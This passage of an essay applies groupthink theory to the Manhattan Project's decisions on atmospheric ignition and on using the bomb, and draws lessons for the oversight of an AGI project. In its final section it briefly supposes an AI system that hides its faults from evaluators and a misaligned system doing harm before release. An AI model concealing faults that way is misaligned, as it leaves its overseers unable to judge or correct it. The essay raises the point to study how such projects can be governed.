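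Robert Wilson, who led the physics research division, organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's effect on civilisation, although Oppenheimer tried to discourage him. Wilson did not resign when Germany surrendered in May 1945. He later said he could not understand why he had not even considered it, except that leaving "simply was not in the air". If his memory is accurate, he was not censoring himself, because he had no doubts to suppress. Finishing the bomb had become a goal in itself, and the war with Japan supplied a new reason to do it. An AGI project that agreed in advance which test results would trigger a pause could also agree which evidence about its rival would trigger one.

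### Who was heard on using the bomb

Truman became President on 12 April 1945 and received his first full briefing on the bomb 13 days later. In a background report for that meeting, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", according to the document collection *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). In early May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise the President. It included three of the government's leading scientific administrators, officials from the Navy and State Departments, and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence served as its Scientific Panel.

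Accounts of the committee's job differ. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* says it was to recommend how to use atomic weapons in the war. The official remit quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History covers wartime controls, publicity, and post-war research and legislation, and does not mention whether to use the bomb.

At the meeting of 31 May, Lawrence suggested a harmless demonstration of the bomb. The members discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would sacrifice the shock of surprise. The next day Byrnes proposed using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and the committee agreed.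 Byrnes was the President's personal representative, so his proposal carried unusual weight.

The members also discussed "undesirable scientists", whom Groves considered indiscreet or disloyal. They agreed that these scientists could not be dismissed until the bomb had been used or at least tested.

Scientists helped with the planning. When the Target Committee (1945) met in Oppenheimer's office that May, the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist William Penney took part, and Bethe joined for one item. Officials welcomed scientists' help in deciding how to use the bomb, but gave much less room to those who questioned whether to use it.

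On 2 June, Compton told his staff at Chicago about the Interim Committee's conclusions. Nine days later, Franck and colleagues replied with a report arguing that the United States could not keep the science secret or control the world's uranium, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international ban. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the Allied nations. The United States could then still use it on Japan if those nations and the American public approved. Even people who thought an arms race was inevitable, they argued, should want to delay it by keeping the bomb secret while the United States built up its lead.

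The Chicago group expected other countries to catch up with America's existing progress in three or four years. For the Soviet Union, this forecast was much more accurate than the decade that officials expected.

Compton sent the report to Stimson with a note that questioned its recommendations but urged him to study it. On 16 June the Scientific Panel answered the Interim Committee's request for advice. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that other scientists disagreed with one another, but wrote that they themselves could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political or military matters. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". The panel lacked some of the most important evidence, the Japanese diplomatic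 cables that the Army was reading.

The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on 21 June. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative, then dissented in writing, asking that the United States warn Japan first. In July the Chicago physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had refused detailed surrender terms. Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from circulating it at Los Alamos. Groves held the petition until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office, and Truman never saw it.

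The dissenters did not speak for all their colleagues. In a July poll of about 150 Chicago scientists, 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a chance to surrender. The target of such a demonstration could have been anything from an empty bay to a naval base. The panel was fair to describe scientific opinion as divided.

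After the war the Army blacked out part of the Chicago report, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. One change replaced a plea not to leave the decision to "military tacticians alone" with vaguer wording.

### Was the second decision an error?

The claim that error correction failed assumes that there was an error, and historians have argued about that for decades. Burr sets out their main positions. Gar Alperovitz thinks that Truman's advisers knew Japan might surrender if the Allies let it keep its emperor and the Soviet Union declared war, and that they wanted the bomb partly as leverage over Moscow. Herbert Bix doubts that a promise about the emperor would have been enough. Richard Frank argues that no Allied leader would have accepted the Japanese army's terms.

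If Alperovitz is right, the officials knew of alternatives but preferred the bomb for reasons they did not make public, so a better discussion might have changed little. The dissenters may have been wrong about ending the war if Frank is right, though they could still have been right about the arms race.

Barton Bernstein's reading is closest to Janis's theory. He argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that America would use the bomb, and Norris similarly calls Truman's choice a decision not to override existing plans. This left the group with too few alternatives, one of the defects Janis lists in group decisions. But Truman had inherited the assumption from Roosevelt's administration, and the Interim Committee had been together for less than a month. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin disagree with Bernstein, arguing that Truman made a real choice between diplomacy and force.

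Secrecy therefore did not keep all criticism from the officials. Written objections reached Stimson's staff and the Scientific Panel, and Bard objected from inside the committee. Critics outside it could submit arguments, but they had no vote, no hearing before the full committee and no way to make Truman read a petition.

### Scores for the Manhattan Project

| Condition | Igniting the atmosphere | Using the bomb | Main reason |
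|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Met | Partly met | The physicists had a strong shared mission, while the Interim Committee was new |
| Insulation | Partly met | Partly met | Critics inside the project could object, but outsiders knew nothing, and Truman never saw the petition |
| Directive leadership | Not met | Met | Oppenheimer followed up Teller's alarm, while the President's representative proposed using the bomb without warning |
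| Lack of methodical procedures | Partly met | Partly met | The physicists used worst-case figures but needed nobody's approval; the committee kept minutes but rejected a demonstration over lunch |
| Homogeneity | Partly met | Partly met | The scientists came from several countries but shared a discipline; the officials came from several departments but had no early opponent of use among them |
| External threat | Met | Partly met | In 1942 Germany seemed to be ahead, but by June 1945 Japan was losing |
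| Low self-esteem | Not met | Partly met | The physicists were confident, while Truman was new to the job and faced a moral dilemma |

The two decisions differed most clearly in leadership, which fits the research on the whole model. Cohesion and external threat were stronger in the decision that went better, the opposite of what Janis would predict. But these scores cover only one project and come from people who know how it ended. The decisions also differed in too many other ways to isolate a cause. For example, physicists could calculate whether nitrogen would burn, and they all wanted the same answer, but no calculation could settle how to weigh Japanese civilians, American soldiers and a future arms race.

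The Manhattan Project shows that a secret project can allow open argument among its own staff, and that it can also keep going after the reason for starting it has disappeared. We cannot tell from this one case how often either would happen.

### Where an AGI project would differ

Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the wartime project was a poor model for AI. The Manhattan Project started from settled science and had a narrow engineering goal. Many of the world's best physicists had fled to the United States, the government spent on an unprecedented scale, and fear of Hitler united the staff. The point about money is out of date, since MacAskill expects a single training run to cost a trillion dollars. The race with China has also brought back fear.

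The first two differences matter most for judging a new system's safety. Everyone at the 1945 test could see whether the bomb worked, but an AI system that hid its faults, as Kokotajlo warned, would give no such sign. Open argument would then be less effective in an AI project than it was at Los Alamos, because there would be no measurement like Segrè's to settle disagreements.

Another difference may help an AGI project avoid groupthink. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, pointed out that the people, intellectual property and money behind AI are mostly in private companies, whereas the government controlled nearly all of the bomb's development. An AGI project's leaders could therefore consult many capable outside critics, at least at first, if they were willing to.

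Vetting could remove some of a project's internal critics. In 1946 Groves told his civilian successor that he had cleared people whose loyalty he doubted because the project needed their knowledge. Wellerstein thinks Szilard was probably one of them. Szilard's petition against using the bomb, the best known of its kind, might never have existed if Groves had refused to clear people he distrusted.

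Gibbons compares AI executives with a President who can launch nuclear weapons alone, and notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch. She says the comparison is limited because a missile does its damage directly, while much of the harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse a released model. This limit applies less to the central decision, because a misaligned system could do harm inside the project before anyone released it.

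Analogies can also be too reassuring. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze 2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects that people usually choose historical comparisons with a comforting end, such as an arms race that the world survived. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), Christopher LaRoche and the host draw a more practical lesson, arguing that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

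Martin and Halina conclude from the bomb's history that experts who create a technology often have little say in how others use it. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, draws the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and so a heavy responsibility. Each is right about a different time. Scientists had influence in 1939, when Szilard helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. By 1945 the government had the scientists' knowledge and no longer needed their consent. AI researchers who want an independent board or a protected way to dissent would have the most leverage before they joined a project.
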